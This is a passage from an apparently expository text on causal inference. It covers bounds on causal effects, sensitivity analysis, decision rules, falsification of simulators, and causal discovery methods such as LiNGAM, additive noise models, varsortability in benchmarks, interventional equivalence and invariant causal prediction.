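The number of types grows very quickly with the number of variables. A binary variable with $k$ binary causes can respond to them in $2^{2^k}$ ways, which is 16 for two causes and more than four billion for five. *Accessible Computation of Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2022) presents software that derives formulas for the bounds from a graph the user draws, but the method is practical only for small graphs.

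In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) train a neural network to estimate bounds instead. They generate random causal models with discrete variables, simulate a dataset from each, and train the network to predict a causal quantity from the dataset. For a new dataset, the network returns a probability distribution over the possible values of that quantity. Bellot and Dhir prove that, with a sufficiently flexible network and unlimited data, the distribution covers exactly the values consistent with the data. The result requires the random models to cover every possible SCM with the same discrete variables.

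The researchers tested the network on two binary variables, with datasets of 10 to 400 observations. It took 4 to 25 milliseconds per dataset, compared with more than a second for an older sampling method. Its intervals had coverage of at least 99%, and with 400 observations they were as narrow as the older method's. But simple formulas already give the exact bounds for two binary variables, and the test gives little evidence about how the network would perform on the larger systems where it would be useful. The shape of the distribution within the bounds also calls for caution, because it depends on how the researchers generated the training models, and more data will not correct it.

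### How strong a confounder would have to be

Manski's bounds allow for extreme confounding, which may be implausible in practice. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a latent confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this kind of argument to defend the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. They argued that if smoking had no effect, some unmeasured factor associated with smoking would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking is.

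Richardson and colleagues describe a simple measure for a binary confounder $U$ whose effect on the outcome is the same with and without treatment. Let $\gamma_0$ be the difference that $U$ makes to the probability of the outcome, and let $\gamma_1$ be the share of treated people who have $U$ minus the share of untreated people who have it. Then

$$\text{true effect} = \text{observed difference} - \gamma_0\gamma_1.$$

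In the AZT example, the observed difference is -0.48, so AZT has no effect if $\gamma_0\gamma_1 = -0.48$. Suppose $U$ is a robust immune system that lowers the risk of death from 90% to 30%, so $\gamma_0 = -0.6$. Then $U$ accounts for the whole difference only if $\gamma_1 = 0.8$, as it would if 90% of the patients who took AZT but only 10% of the others had robust immune systems. A doctor who does not believe the imbalance is that large can conclude that AZT saves lives, although a weaker confounder could still account for part of the difference.

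The data contain no direct evidence about $U$, so this conclusion is only as good as the doctor's judgement. Richardson and colleagues describe an HIV vaccine study in which the analysts asked ten experts for a plausible range for a similar quantity. They also advise analysts to choose the range without letting the results influence it.

### Choosing an action

A decision-maker may have to act even if the bounds do not show which action is better. They can follow the maximin rule and choose the action with the best worst case, or follow the minimax regret rule and choose the action whose largest possible loss relative to the best alternative is smallest.

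For the clinic without the letter, the two rules agree. The worst-case recovery rate is 0.4 if everyone takes the drug and 0.2 if nobody does, so maximin recommends the drug. Giving it to everyone could lose up to 0.3, while giving it to nobody could lose up to 0.7, so minimax regret also recommends it. The two rules would disagree if the observed recovery rates were still 80% and 40% but only a tenth of the patients had taken the drug.

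| | Half took the drug | A tenth took the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate if everyone takes it | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.08 to 0.98 |
| Recovery rate if nobody takes it | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Largest regret if everyone takes it | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Largest regret if nobody takes it | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Maximin recommends | drug | no drug |
| Minimax regret recommends | drug | drug |

Maximin compares only the lower ends of the ranges, so it tends to reject actions that few people have tried. Minimax regret effectively compares the midpoints, as *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) also finds for a related problem. In the last column, the midpoints are 0.53 with the drug and 0.41 without it.

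Neither rule is entirely satisfactory. If nobody has ever taken a drug, positivity fails and the drug's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Maximin would then never prefer it to a treatment with any recorded success, while minimax regret would prefer it to any treatment known to work less than half the time. A doctor who knows some pharmacology would want to narrow that range before using either rule.

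The clinic can reduce its maximum regret further if it can give different treatments to similar patients. When half the patients in the records took the drug, the best choice is to give it to 70%. If the drug is worse by 0.3, the loss is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and if it is better by 0.7, the loss is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports a similar result by Manski for missing outcome data, in which everyone should receive the same treatment only if it is better under every possibility. Splitting patients at random is also an experiment, so the results can show which treatment to use later.

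With the letter as an instrument, the effect is at least 0.06, so both rules recommend the drug for everyone. Bounds from an instrument can also guide decisions about individual patients. In the simulations of *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), treatment rules based on such bounds continued to perform well as hidden confounding increased, while rules from methods that assume no hidden confounders got worse.

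### Testing a simulator against records

Bounds can also show that a causal model is wrong. If a simulator predicts that 95% of the clinic's patients would recover if everyone took the drug, that prediction is inconsistent with the records, because the upper bound is 90%. But the bounds can't show whether a prediction of 45% or one of 85% is correct.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, applied this idea to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with hospital records from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis. Each hour, doctors chose doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the researchers grouped these choices into 25 possible actions.

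Manski's bounds are very wide for a sequence of such actions, because few patients receive any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues therefore derived bounds for subgroups whose measurements stay within chosen ranges. A patient counts towards a subgroup if her measurements were in range until her treatment first departed from the sequence under study. Relative to the range of possible outcomes, the width of the bounds is

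$$1 - P(\text{patient received the whole sequence} \mid \text{subgroup}),$$

so the bounds are narrow where doctors usually gave that sequence to such patients. The bounds remain valid however strongly unrecorded information influenced the doctors.

The researchers used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities, and the rest to test them. Each hypothesis was that the simulator's average for a subgroup was at least the lower bound or at most the upper bound. To keep the outcomes bounded, they replaced extreme measurements with the 20th or 80th percentile. They also corrected for the number of tests, keeping the chance of any false rejection below 5%.

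The tests rejected hypotheses about ten of the quantities. Pulse's values were too low for blood chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. For chloride, the tests rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses using the subgroup bounds, compared with 1 of 46 using Manski's original bounds. For potassium, they rejected 13 of 94 using the subgroup bounds and none of 46 using Manski's.

Comparing the simulator directly with patients who received the same treatment would have been misleading. In two examples involving blood bicarbonate, the test rejected the simulation that looked closer to the records. It did not reject the other, which differed more from the records, because latent confounding could have accounted for the difference.

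A simulator that passes every test may still be wrong, since its predictions only have to lie within the bounds. Cornish and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply if patients respond differently to treatment by the time doctors use the simulator.

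## Assumptions about mechanisms and simplicity that select one model

Markov equivalent graphs fit the same data only because their mechanisms can take almost any form. If an analyst allows only certain kinds of mechanism, just one of the graphs may still fit. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews many such restrictions.

### Linear equations with non-Gaussian noise

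Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, in 2006. It assumes linear equations, no latent confounders, no feedback, and independent noise terms that are not Gaussian. With two variables, let the true model be

$$X = N_X, \qquad Y = bX + N_Y,$$

where $b$ is not zero and the noise terms have variances $v_X$ and $v_Y$. With unlimited data, a regression of $Y$ on $X$ has slope $b$ and residual $N_Y$, which is independent of $X$. A regression of $X$ on $Y$ has slope $a$ and residual $R$, where

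$$a = \frac{b\,v_X}{b^2 v_X + v_Y}, \qquad R = X - aY = (1 - ab)N_X - aN_Y.$$

Least squares always makes the residual uncorrelated with the regressor, so a correlation test would not reveal a problem with the second regression. But $Y = bN_X + N_Y$ and $R$ are linear combinations of the same two noise terms. According to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such combinations can be independent only if every noise term that appears in both is Gaussian. So if either $N_X$ or $N_Y$ is non-Gaussian, $R$ depends on $Y$.

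For example, when $b = 1$ and both noise terms are uniform between -1 and 1, the reverse slope is 0.5 and the residual is $(N_X - N_Y)/2$. If $Y = 2$, both noise terms must equal 1, so the residual is 0. If $Y = 0$, the residual can be anywhere from -1 to 1. In the correct direction, the residual has the same range whatever the value of $X$.

With Gaussian noise, the asymmetry disappears. In Model A, where $X$ causes $Y$ with slope 0.6, regressing $X$ on $Y$ leaves the residual $0.64N_X - 0.6N_Y$. This residual has variance 0.64 and is independent of $Y$, so it can serve as the noise term of Model B, where $Y$ causes $X$.

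The DirectLiNGAM algorithm extends the comparison to more variables. It finds a variable that is independent of the residuals when the others are regressed on it, puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its contribution from the rest and repeats. In the chain $X \to Y \to Z$ with coefficients 0.8 and 0.5, IDA could only narrow the effect of $X$ on $Z$ to 0.4 or 0. If the noise is non-Gaussian and the other assumptions hold, DirectLiNGAM gives 0.4.

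When the noise is nearly Gaussian, a finite sample carries little information about direction. Latent confounders and measurement error cause a different problem, because they add further components to the mixtures. If $U$ and the noise terms in Model C were non-Gaussian, the residual would depend on the regressor whichever variable was regressed on the other. An analyst could then see that no two-variable LiNGAM fits, unless she simply chose the direction with the weaker dependence.

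Some confounders cannot be detected from the regression residual. If the hidden variable is an exact copy of $X$, as in the construction of Ilse and colleagues, regressing $Y$ on $X$ leaves a residual that is independent of $X$ whatever the noise distribution, although the true effect of $X$ on $Y$ could be any number. Non-Gaussian noise can therefore remove the need to know the causal direction in advance, but not the need to assume that there are no latent confounders.

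### Additive noise models

An additive noise model lets the cause act through a curve,

$$Y = f(X) + N_Y,$$

with the noise independent of $X$. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2008 that a nonlinear $f$ usually makes the direction identifiable, even if the noise is Gaussian.

Suppose cars braking from a speed of $v$ metres per second stop after $v^2/10$ metres, give or take up to 5 metres at any speed. A car that stopped after 10 metres was then travelling at between 7.1 and 12.2 metres per second, and one that stopped after 90 metres at between 29.2 and 30.8. The uncertainty about speed shrinks as the distance grows, so no equation of the form "speed equals a function of distance plus independent noise" can reproduce the data.

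An analyst chooses a direction by fitting a curve each way and testing whether the residuals are independent of the regressor. How well each curve predicts is irrelevant, since stopping distance predicts high speeds very accurately without causing them. The test can give the wrong answer if a curve fits badly. For example, if she fits a straight line to the braking data, the residuals depend on speed even in the correct direction.

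The method cannot choose a direction when the relationship is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. It can also fail when the noise is not additive. Real stopping distances probably vary more at high speeds, so the residuals would depend on the regressor whichever variable is the regressor. Ni describes wider families that allow the size of the noise to change with the cause, or the scale to be distorted after the noise is added. Researchers have proved that the direction is usually identifiable in these families too. But wider families impose weaker restrictions, and with no restriction both directions always fit.

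### Equal error variances

Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2014 that a linear-Gaussian graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. A variable without causes then has exactly that variance, and every other variable has more because its causes add to it. The variable with the smallest variance therefore comes first in the causal order, and the analyst can remove its contribution from the other variables and look for the next.

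For example, let $X = N_X$ and $Y = 0.75X + N_Y$, with both noise variances equal to 1. The variance of $Y$ is 1.5625, which is larger than that of $X$, so the method correctly gives $X$ as the cause. The correlation between them is 0.6, and dividing $Y$ by its standard deviation, 1.25, gives Model A. If we divide $Y$ by 1.5625 instead, the data fit the reverse model $X = 0.75Y + N_X$ perfectly, with both noise variances equal to 0.64. A mile is about 1.6 kilometres, so recording $Y$ in miles instead of kilometres would make the method give the wrong cause.

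The assumption may fail even when every variable is measured in the same units. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may vary much less than the cause.

Counts have a natural scale, which avoids the problem of units. A Poisson variable with a constant rate has a variance equal to its mean. If the rate depends on other variables, the variance exceeds the mean, so excess variance can reveal a cause that the analyst has not yet placed in the causal order. Ni warns that a latent confounder or the wrong choice of distribution can produce the same excess.

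### Choosing the shorter description

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose a more general principle that does not commit the analyst to one family of equations. It uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(s)$ of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$ and then stops, and the complexity of a distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The principle compares

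$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) \quad \text{with} \quad K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y))$$

and prefers $X \to Y$ if the first sum is smaller.

The mechanism that produces a cause is normally separate from the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect, so knowing one should not help to describe the other. If so, no description of the joint distribution can be shorter than separate descriptions of the two mechanisms. If the joint distribution is instead split in the wrong direction, into the distribution of the effect and the distribution of the cause given the effect, the two parts usually share information, and describing them separately repeats it.

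In Janzing and Schölkopf's main example, $X$ is -1 or 1 with equal probability, and $Y$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu + \lambda X$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. We can picture a switch that sets a machine to fill bags with 400 or 600 grams of flour on average, so that $\mu = 500$ and $\lambda = 100$. If the switch causes the weight, the description consists of a fair coin and a Gaussian that shifts. If the weight causes the switch setting, we first need $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ to describe a distribution of weights with two humps. The mechanism is then

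$$P(X = 1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{\lambda(y - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which contains the same numbers again. The weight at which the two settings become equally likely lies exactly halfway between the humps, and the steepness of the curve matches their width and separation. Such a match would be a strange coincidence if the mechanism had nothing to do with the distribution of weights.

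Janzing and Schölkopf reject $Y \to X$ on this ground alone, without comparing it with $X \to Y$. If every graph involves such repetition, they reject all the graphs and suspect a latent common cause, selection bias or feedback. They also prove that for two variables the longer sum is at most about twice the shorter one.

*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) states that the independence of mechanisms is an extra postulate. Without it, the algorithmic counterpart of the Markov condition identifies only the equivalence class, because the shortest description of two strings has essentially the same length whichever string comes first. Even with the postulate, Models A and B cannot be separated, since their joint distribution is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$. The postulate can also fail in engineered systems. In the heated house, the controller's coefficient of -0.5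 is set to match the heat loss of 0.5, so describing the two mechanisms separately repeats a number even though the graph is correct.

Nobody can apply the rule exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute $K(s)$ for every string $s$. We could then write a second program that uses it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits, or above a larger number if the first program is very long. The second program would be far shorter than the chosen number of bits, but it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity. But a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the same string, and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop.

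The complexity also depends on the programming language. A program in one language becomes a program in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of an interpreter. This constant is the same for every string but may be thousands of bits. If the two directions take 1,000 and 1,010 bits in one language, another language with a built-in command for the S-shaped curve above could reverse the order. In the flour example, the repeated numbers need more bits as we specify them more precisely, and their length eventually exceeds any constant. Greater precision does not settle which direction is simpler if the two differ only in the type of formula.

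Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so researchers replace it with a computable measure, such as the minimum description length (MDL) of the data under a chosen class of models. The choice of class then strongly affects which causal model is selected. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* makes a similar choice when it specifies the priors. Under Pearl's broad definition of a causal assumption, a preference for short descriptions counts as one.

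### Finite factored sets

All these methods start from a list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that the list already contains information about the world, and that this information may be wrong. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant starts instead from a finite set of possible situations and a probability for each. Any way of sorting the situations into groups counts as a variable.

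This creates variables that are exact functions of one another, which standard causal discovery handles badly. Garrabrant replaces the causal graph with a factorization, which is a set of variables, called factors, such that each combination of their values corresponds to exactly one situation. For example, the four situations 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be factored into the first bit and the second bit, or into the first bit and the exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

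The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors, and $X$ is before $Y$ if the history of $X$ is a proper subset of the history of $Y$. The factors are independent, so orthogonal variables are independent too. Garrabrant's main theorem extends this to conditional independence, giving a counterpart of d-separation.

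A noisy line carries one bit at a time. $X$ is the bit sent, $Y$ is the bit received, and $V$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when an error occurs.

| X (sent) | Y (received) | V (error) | Share of transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 24% |

Errors affect 20% of the zeros sent and 20% of the ones, so $V$ is independent of $X$. But 37% of the ones received are errors, compared with 10% of the zeros, so $V$ is not independent of $Y$. Garrabrant's argument uses only the first of these facts, and the fact that $V$ varies:

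1. $Y$ and $V$ together determine $X$, so every factor in the history of $X$ is in the history of $Y$ or of $V$.
2. $X$ and $V$ are orthogonal, so no factor in the history of $X$ is in the history of $V$. The whole history of $X$ is therefore in the history of $Y$.
3. By the same argument with $X$ and $V$ exchanged, the whole history of $V$ is in the history of $Y$.
4. $V$ varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor belongs to the history of $Y$ but not to that of $X$, so $X$ is before $Y$.

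The proof covers models with extra factors that no observation reveals. It resembles the LiNGAM argument, with $V$ as the residual, because the error is independent of the bit sent but not of the bit received.

The inference assumes that the independence of $X$ and $V$ comes from the factors rather than a coincidence in the probabilities, which is a form of faithfulness. The inference fails when zeros and ones are equally common among both the bits sent and the bits received. $V$ is then independent of both $X$ and $Y$, so the argument would put $X$ before $Y$ and $Y$ before $X$. People's heights and ages would meet this condition if we recorded only whether each was above the median.

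$X$ can also be "before" $Y$ without causing it. Suppose $X$ is the reading on a display that always copies the bit sent, rather than the bit itself. The table stays the same and $X$ is still before $Y$, but changing the display would not change the bit received. Garrabrant accordingly presents the method as a way to infer time and to tell basic concepts from derived ones. It is an open question whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from a list of independences.

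### How benchmarks flatter the algorithms

Researchers usually test causal discovery algorithms on simulated data, where they know the true graph. Reisach and colleagues found that in common simulations, variance tends to increase from cause to effect, so the variances reveal much of the causal order. They define varsortability as the fraction of directed paths whose last variable has a higher variance than the first. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is about what chance would give. In their linear simulations, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

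Variance tends to increase from cause to effect in these simulations because each variable adds its own noise to what it inherits from its causes. The simulations also draw coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, so two thirds of the arrows amplify the variation they pass on. Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. It matched the performance of NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimization. When the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, neither algorithm recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability, which measures how consistently variance increases along the causal order, was only 0.57.

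In a simulated chain, the correlations between neighbouring variables tend to grow along the causal order even after rescaling, so a simple rule can still guess the direction of the chain more often than not.

These findings cast doubt on some evidence that such algorithms are robust. Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, tested twelve algorithms on more than 2,400 simulated datasets that violated one assumption or another. The algorithms based on continuous optimization performed well in every scenario except a change of scale. But the linear simulations used the same range of coefficients and equal noise variances, so the order of the variances may have survived most of the other violations and helped the algorithms.

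Kugler and colleagues compared FLOP, DirectLiNGAM and VarSortRegress, three algorithms that rely on different information. FLOP searches for the graph with the best BIC score and returns a CPDAG, from which the researchers picked one graph at random. It uses only variances and covariances, so it needs covariance-faithfulness but not Gaussian noise. VarSortRegress is a version of the variance-sorting program. The main simulations had 50 variables, 1,000 observations and moderately non-Gaussian noise.

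On random graphs with an average of four causes per variable, FLOP came closer to the true graph than DirectLiNGAM, although the simulations satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions and FLOP cannot distinguish equivalent graphs. The equivalence classes were so small that guessing the remaining directions cost FLOP little. On chains without colliders, each class has 50 members. There FLOP found the right skeleton but guessed the directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better. Further simulations changed one feature at a time:

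| Change | FLOP | DirectLiNGAM | VarSortRegress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser random graphs | much worse | stable | stable |
| Noise closer to Gaussian | stable | fails | stable |
| Larger coefficients, in chains | stable | stable | better |

A benchmark's designer can therefore make each algorithm win by choosing suitable graphs, noise and coefficients. Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers should state these choices as assumptions. An analyst could assume that the true graph has no Markov equivalents, or that variance increases along the causal order, just as others assume non-Gaussian noise. Kugler and colleagues cite evidence that variance does increase this way in some real data. They also doubt that anyone can design a neutral benchmark. For instance, one method of removing the variance order makes the coefficients smaller, which brings the models closer to violating faithfulness.

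The ranking can also depend on the measure of success. On denser graphs with uniform noise, FLOP's graphs needed fewer corrections to their arrows than DirectLiNGAM's. But DirectLiNGAM's graphs more often led to a valid set of variables to adjust for, which matters more for predicting the effects of interventions.

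## Experiments and changing environments

Experiments can single out one graph in a Markov equivalence class without special assumptions about noise or mechanisms. We again start with systems that have no latent confounders or feedback.

### What one experiment rules out

Hauser and Bühlmann extend Markov equivalence to a list of experiments. The targets of an experiment are the variables the experimenter randomizes, and passive observation counts as an experiment with no targets. Two graphs belong to the same interventional Markov equivalence class if they can generate the same combinations of distributions, one distribution per experiment.

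Randomizing a variable removes the arrows into it. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that two Markov equivalent graphs remain equivalent under a list of experiments if and only if, for every experiment on the list, they have the same skeleton after we delete the arrows into the randomized variables. The next table applies this criterion to the three gene models.

| Graph | Lines left after randomizing Y | Lines left after randomizing X |
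|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y – Z | X – Y and Y – Z |
| X ← Y → Z | X – Y and Y – Z | Y – Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | X – Y | Y – Z |

The three entries for $Y$ all differ, so one experiment on $Y$ identifies the graph. Switching $Y$ on makes only $Z$ more active in the first graph, both $X$ and $Z$ in the second, and only $X$ in the third. An experiment on $X$ can confirm or reject the first graph, but it cannot distinguish between the other two.

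More generally, an experiment reveals the direction of every line between a target and a variable that is not a target, and Meek's rules may then determine the direction of others. In a chain of 50 variables without colliders, any of the 50 could be the first cause. Randomizing the middle variable shows which side the first cause is on, and this determines the direction of every arrow on the other side. An experimenter can repeat this on the remaining stretch and find the whole graph in at most five experiments.

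The criterion requires every variable to be left unrandomized at least once. An experimenter who randomizes $X$ every time cannot distinguish $Y \to X$ from no connection, because $X$ and $Y$ are independent in the experiment either way. Passive data or a second experiment that randomizes only $Y$ would distinguish the two.

### Soft interventions

Randomization is a hard intervention, but many interventions in practice are soft, meaning they leave the variable dependent on its causes. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, note that common techniques for suppressing or activating genes often have only modest effects, and that even gene deletion may fail in some cells.

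Their criterion adds one node to the graph for each experiment, with arrows to its targets, much like Dawid's regime variable $F$. If passive data are available, two graphs are equivalent if and only if their enlarged graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures. For a soft intervention on $Y$, the new node forms a v-structure with $X$ in the first gene model, with $Z$ in the third and with neither in the second. One soft intervention on $Y$ therefore also identifies the graph. If $X \to Y \to Z$ is true, for example, the intervention changes how $Y$ depends on $X$, but not how often $X$ is active or how $Z$ depends on $Y$.

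Yang and colleagues prove that, with passive data, soft and hard interventions on the same targets always give the same equivalence class, as Hauser and Bühlmann had conjectured. Without passive data, the classes can differ. Suppose $X \to Y$, and a biologist has data from one soft intervention on $X$ and another on $Y$. The two datasets differ in both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$, so a model with $Y \to X$ can fit them equally well by changing both $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$. Hard interventions would reveal the direction, because only randomizing $Y$ would make the two variables independent.

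### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012; first presented in 2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments are needed to identify any causal graph on $N$ variables. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, $N - 1$ experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, even when each experiment is chosen based on earlier results. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, the number falls to $\log_2 N + 1$, with the logarithm rounded down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

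The proof considers what each experiment shows about a pair of variables.

- If the experimenter randomizes only $V$, and $W$ depends on $V$ whatever else she conditions on, then $V \to W$. If some set makes them independent, either $W \to V$ or the two are not adjacent.
- If she randomizes neither, she learns whether they are adjacent but perhaps not the direction.
- If she randomizes both, she learns nothing about the pair.

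Each pair of variables therefore needs two informative tests. One plan is to number eight variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomizes exactly one member. A fourth, passive experiment shows which pairs are adjacent. It is necessary only because the first three all randomize variable 111. With seven variables, three experiments are enough because the number 111 can be left unused.

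Randomizing hundreds of variables at once is rarely practical. If each experiment can have at most $k$ targets, with $k$ less than half of $N$, Eberhardt and colleagues give the bound

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

For 64 variables and at most eight targets, this is 19 experiments, compared with 63 for single targets and 7 with no limit.

In the worst case, the graph is complete and the experimenter happens to randomize its variables in order from last effect to first cause. She needs far fewer experiments when observational data have already directed most of the arrows. The results assume perfect knowledge of the independences in each experiment, so they give the number of experiments but not the number of observations each one needs.

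### Latent confounders and unknown targets

With latent confounders, hard interventions can reveal more than soft ones. In the training lottery, the independences in passive data left open whether winning affects employment directly. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, use the same two graphs, one with this direct effect and one without. If the employment office assigns attendance at random, ignoring the lottery, the lottery can be related to employment only if winning affects employment directly. A soft intervention, such as paying travel costs, leaves attendance dependent on both the lottery and motivation, so the two graphs still imply the same independences.

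Zhou and colleagues give a criterion for equivalence under any list of hard interventions. For each pair of experiments, they draw one copy of the causal graph per experiment and delete the arrows into that experiment's targets. They then add a node that points to the variables targeted in only one of the two experiments, and convert the result into a maximal ancestral graph (MAG), with a small adjustment for differences that the data cannot locate. Two causal graphs are equivalent if and only if, for every pair of experiments, their MAGs meet the usual conditions for Markov equivalence.

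Many graphs still remain indistinguishable. Zhou and colleagues sampled random graphs with latent confounders and counted how many graphs were equivalent to each one, given two datasets that each came from passive observation or an experiment on one variable. With three measured variables, there are 200 possible graphs, and on average about 20 were equivalent under hard interventions and 31 under soft ones. With four, there are 34,752 possible graphs, and the averages were about 680 and 1,220. The averages for four variables are rough because they come from only 30 sampled graphs, with standard errors of about 230 and 360. The definition of equivalence also leaves out inequality constraints, which could distinguish some of the remaining graphs.

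Sometimes the experimenter doesn't know which variables an intervention affected, as when a biologist adds a chemical to cells. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets* (Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2020) compares a graph where $X$ affects $Y$ and the two share a latent confounder with a graph that has only $Y \to X$. If the chemical is known to act on $X$ alone, a change in the distribution of $Y$ rules out the second graph. If it might also act on $Y$, the second graph fits too.

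The data can still provide some information about the targets. For instance, if the distribution of $X$ changes, the first graph is incompatible with a chemical that acts only on $Y$. Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore define equivalence for pairs made up of a graph and a list of targets. Their version of FCI finds every arrowhead and tail that all the equivalent pairs share.

### Invariant causal prediction

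Laws, weather and local customs also disturb causal systems, and data from several places or periods can sometimes replace experiments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such data to find the direct causes of one target variable $Y$. They assume that some set $S^*$ of measured variables satisfies

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

in every environment $e$, where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise are always the same and the noise is independent of $X^e_{S^*}$. The direct causes of $Y$ have this property if there are no latent confounders between them and $Y$, and the changes between environments do not alter the mechanism that produces $Y$. The distributions of the other variables may change in any way, and the analyst need not know what changed them.

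The method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

1. For each set $S$ of possible predictors, test whether the distribution of $Y$ given $S$ is the same in every environment.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every set that passed.

Suppose rainfall $X$ affects the harvest $Y$, which affects farm income $Z$, with $Y = X + N_Y$ and $Z = Y + N_Z$. Both noise terms have variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in one region and 4 in another.

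| Predictors of the harvest | First region | Second region | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 2 | variance 5 | no |
| Rainfall | slope 1, residual variance 1 | the same | yes |
| Income | slope 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | slope 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | no |
| Rainfall and income | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | the same | yes |

Rainfall is the only variable in both sets that pass, so the method reports it as a cause. The set in the last row passes even though it includes an effect of the harvest. As *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) points out, several invariant models can remain when some variables are never disturbed. Data from a third region, where income varied more for unrelated reasons, would rule out the set in the last row.

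Peters and colleagues' method reports a false cause with probability at most $\alpha$, the error rate of each test. The true set $S^*$ passes with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and when it does, the reported variables must all belong to it. This guarantee holds without faithfulness. The heated house violates faithfulness, and colder winters there would not change the distribution of indoor temperatures. The empty set would therefore pass, and the method would report no causes. It also reports none when all the data come from a single environment.

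Finding all the causes of $Y$ requires environments that differ enough. In linear-Gaussian models, separate interventions on every variable except $Y$ are sufficient if each one shifts the variable's mean or changes its noise variance. In some graphs, a single intervention on a well-placed cause is enough.

Peters and colleagues tested the method on 6,170 yeast genes. They used 160 ordinary cultures as one environment and strains with a deleted gene as the other, and held back the deletions that would have revealed the answers. The method reported eight causal pairs that they could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and IDA, which used only the ordinary cultures, had two correct pairs among its top eight. Eight pairs is a small yield from so much data. When the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, the method reported 21 pairs, of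 which 9 were correct.

### When invariance fails

If the second region also has better soil, the equation for the harvest changes, and rainfall fails the test. Usually every other set of variables fails too, so the method returns no variables. A wrong set might pass by accident, but Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the variables returned are still direct or indirect causes with high probability.

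Latent confounders can break the invariance even when the causal effect is constant. In Model D, the observed slope of $Y$ on $X$ is

$$-0.2 + \frac{0.8}{\operatorname{Var}(X)},$$

where $-0.2$ is the causal effect and 0.8 is the covariance that the hidden variable $U$ creates. In a second environment, where extra noise raises the variance of $X$ from 1 to 4, the observed slope falls from 0.6 to 0. The set $\{X\}$ therefore fails, although it contains the only measured cause.

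*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) proposes a different test for linear models with latent confounders. It looks for a slope $\gamma$ such that the covariance between $X$ and the residual $Y - \gamma X$ is the same in every environment. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.6 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the condition is

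$$0.6 - \gamma = 0 - 4\gamma,$$

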